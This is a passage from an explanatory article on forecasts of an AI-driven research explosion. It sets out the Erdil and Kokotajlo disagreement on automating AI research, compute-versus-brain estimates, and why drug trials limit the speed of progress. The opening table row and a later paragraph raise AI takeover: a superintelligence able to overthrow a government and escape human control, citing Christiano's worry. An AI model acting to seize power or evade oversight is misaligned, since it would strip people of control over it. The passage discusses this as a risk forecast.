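| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, within a year | About 33% |

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree partly about how soon AI could do all of AI research. Kokotajlo thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. In 2025, Erdil doubted that research would be much easier to automate than other work done on a computer.

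They also disagree about what would happen next. Kokotajlo expects progress to speed up greatly. He thinks weaknesses such as AI needing far more data than people do would then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil expects sustained progress to require more chips and more real-world data, which would come from using AI throughout the economy. He therefore thinks much of the economy has to be automated before progress speeds up greatly, while Kokotajlo thinks the speedup can come first.

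Moderate differences on two steps can produce a large gap in the final forecast. In a hypothetical example, someone who thinks full automation of AI research within three years is 75% likely, and that a long-lasting loop would then be 70% likely, would put the chance of both at about 53%. Someone who puts the same steps at 45% and 33% would get about 15%.

Neither forecast rests on much direct evidence. In 2025 Erdil called his own arguments "not very strong" and said that if they failed, a software-driven explosion would be about as likely as not. The probability he gives has since gone up, or at least stayed as high while covering a much shorter period. Kokotajlo also says he is uncertain how far progress would accelerate.

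Events in 2027 should help show whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. Repeating METR's assessment would be a more direct test. Erdil's position would be harder to defend if software progress kept getting faster while companies gave researchers few extra chips, whereas a pace that settled at around twice the old rate would count against Kokotajlo.

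Kokotajlo's and Christiano's forecasts both assume that nobody substantially slows the companies down. AI research may need less permission than a clinical trial does, but governments could still restrict it, or companies could agree to slow it. Anthropic says its chief executive, Amodei, has called for coordination on the pace of development.

### What would still have to hold elsewhere

Suppose an explosion does happen, and by 2029 a company has AI that is better than any human expert at AI research. Of the five requirements for a useful shortcut, this AI would help most with the requirement that scaled ability extends to messy work. A much better learning method might let AI learn a job from about as much experience as a person needs.

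Reed's doubt about testing a learning method inside a data centre would still apply. The general improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-6 is a good reason to expect some progress on messy work, but GPT-6 still can't edit Patel's videos.

An explosion could also end any shortage of AI workers. In a 2025 essay, Erdil estimated that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10^21 calculations a second. He put a human brain at 10^15, so the chips matched only about four million brains. He expected AI to need at least as much computing power as the people it replaced, at least initially. If software became 100,000 times as efficient at both training and running models, the same chips would match 400 billion brains. But the company would still have the same number of laboratory mice and trial patients.

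More capable AI might find shortcuts that people have missed where the information already exists, and drugs that doctors already prescribe would be a good place to look. It could not create a shortcut where none exists, so it still could not forecast the weather for a particular day next year.

In 2020, British researchers took about three months to show that dexamethasone, a steroid in use since around 1960, cut deaths among covid patients on ventilators by about a third. Others had designed the molecule, tested it in animals and built factories to make it decades earlier, so the researchers could skip those steps. A superintelligence might find many more uses like this among the thousands of drugs already approved. Each use would still need a trial, but it could be short if patients improved quickly.

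Regulators, hospitals and patients would also have to agree, and they might become more cautious if the technology had changed completely in a year. A system that could overthrow a government would not need a regulator's approval, although drugs would still take time to act. Christiano worries about this case, and thinks people might have little chance of controlling a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

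Trials for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's could take years. If a company began treating its last volunteers in January 2030 and followed them for five years, it would have no result before 2035, unless AI had found a reliable early sign of decline in existing long-term patient records.
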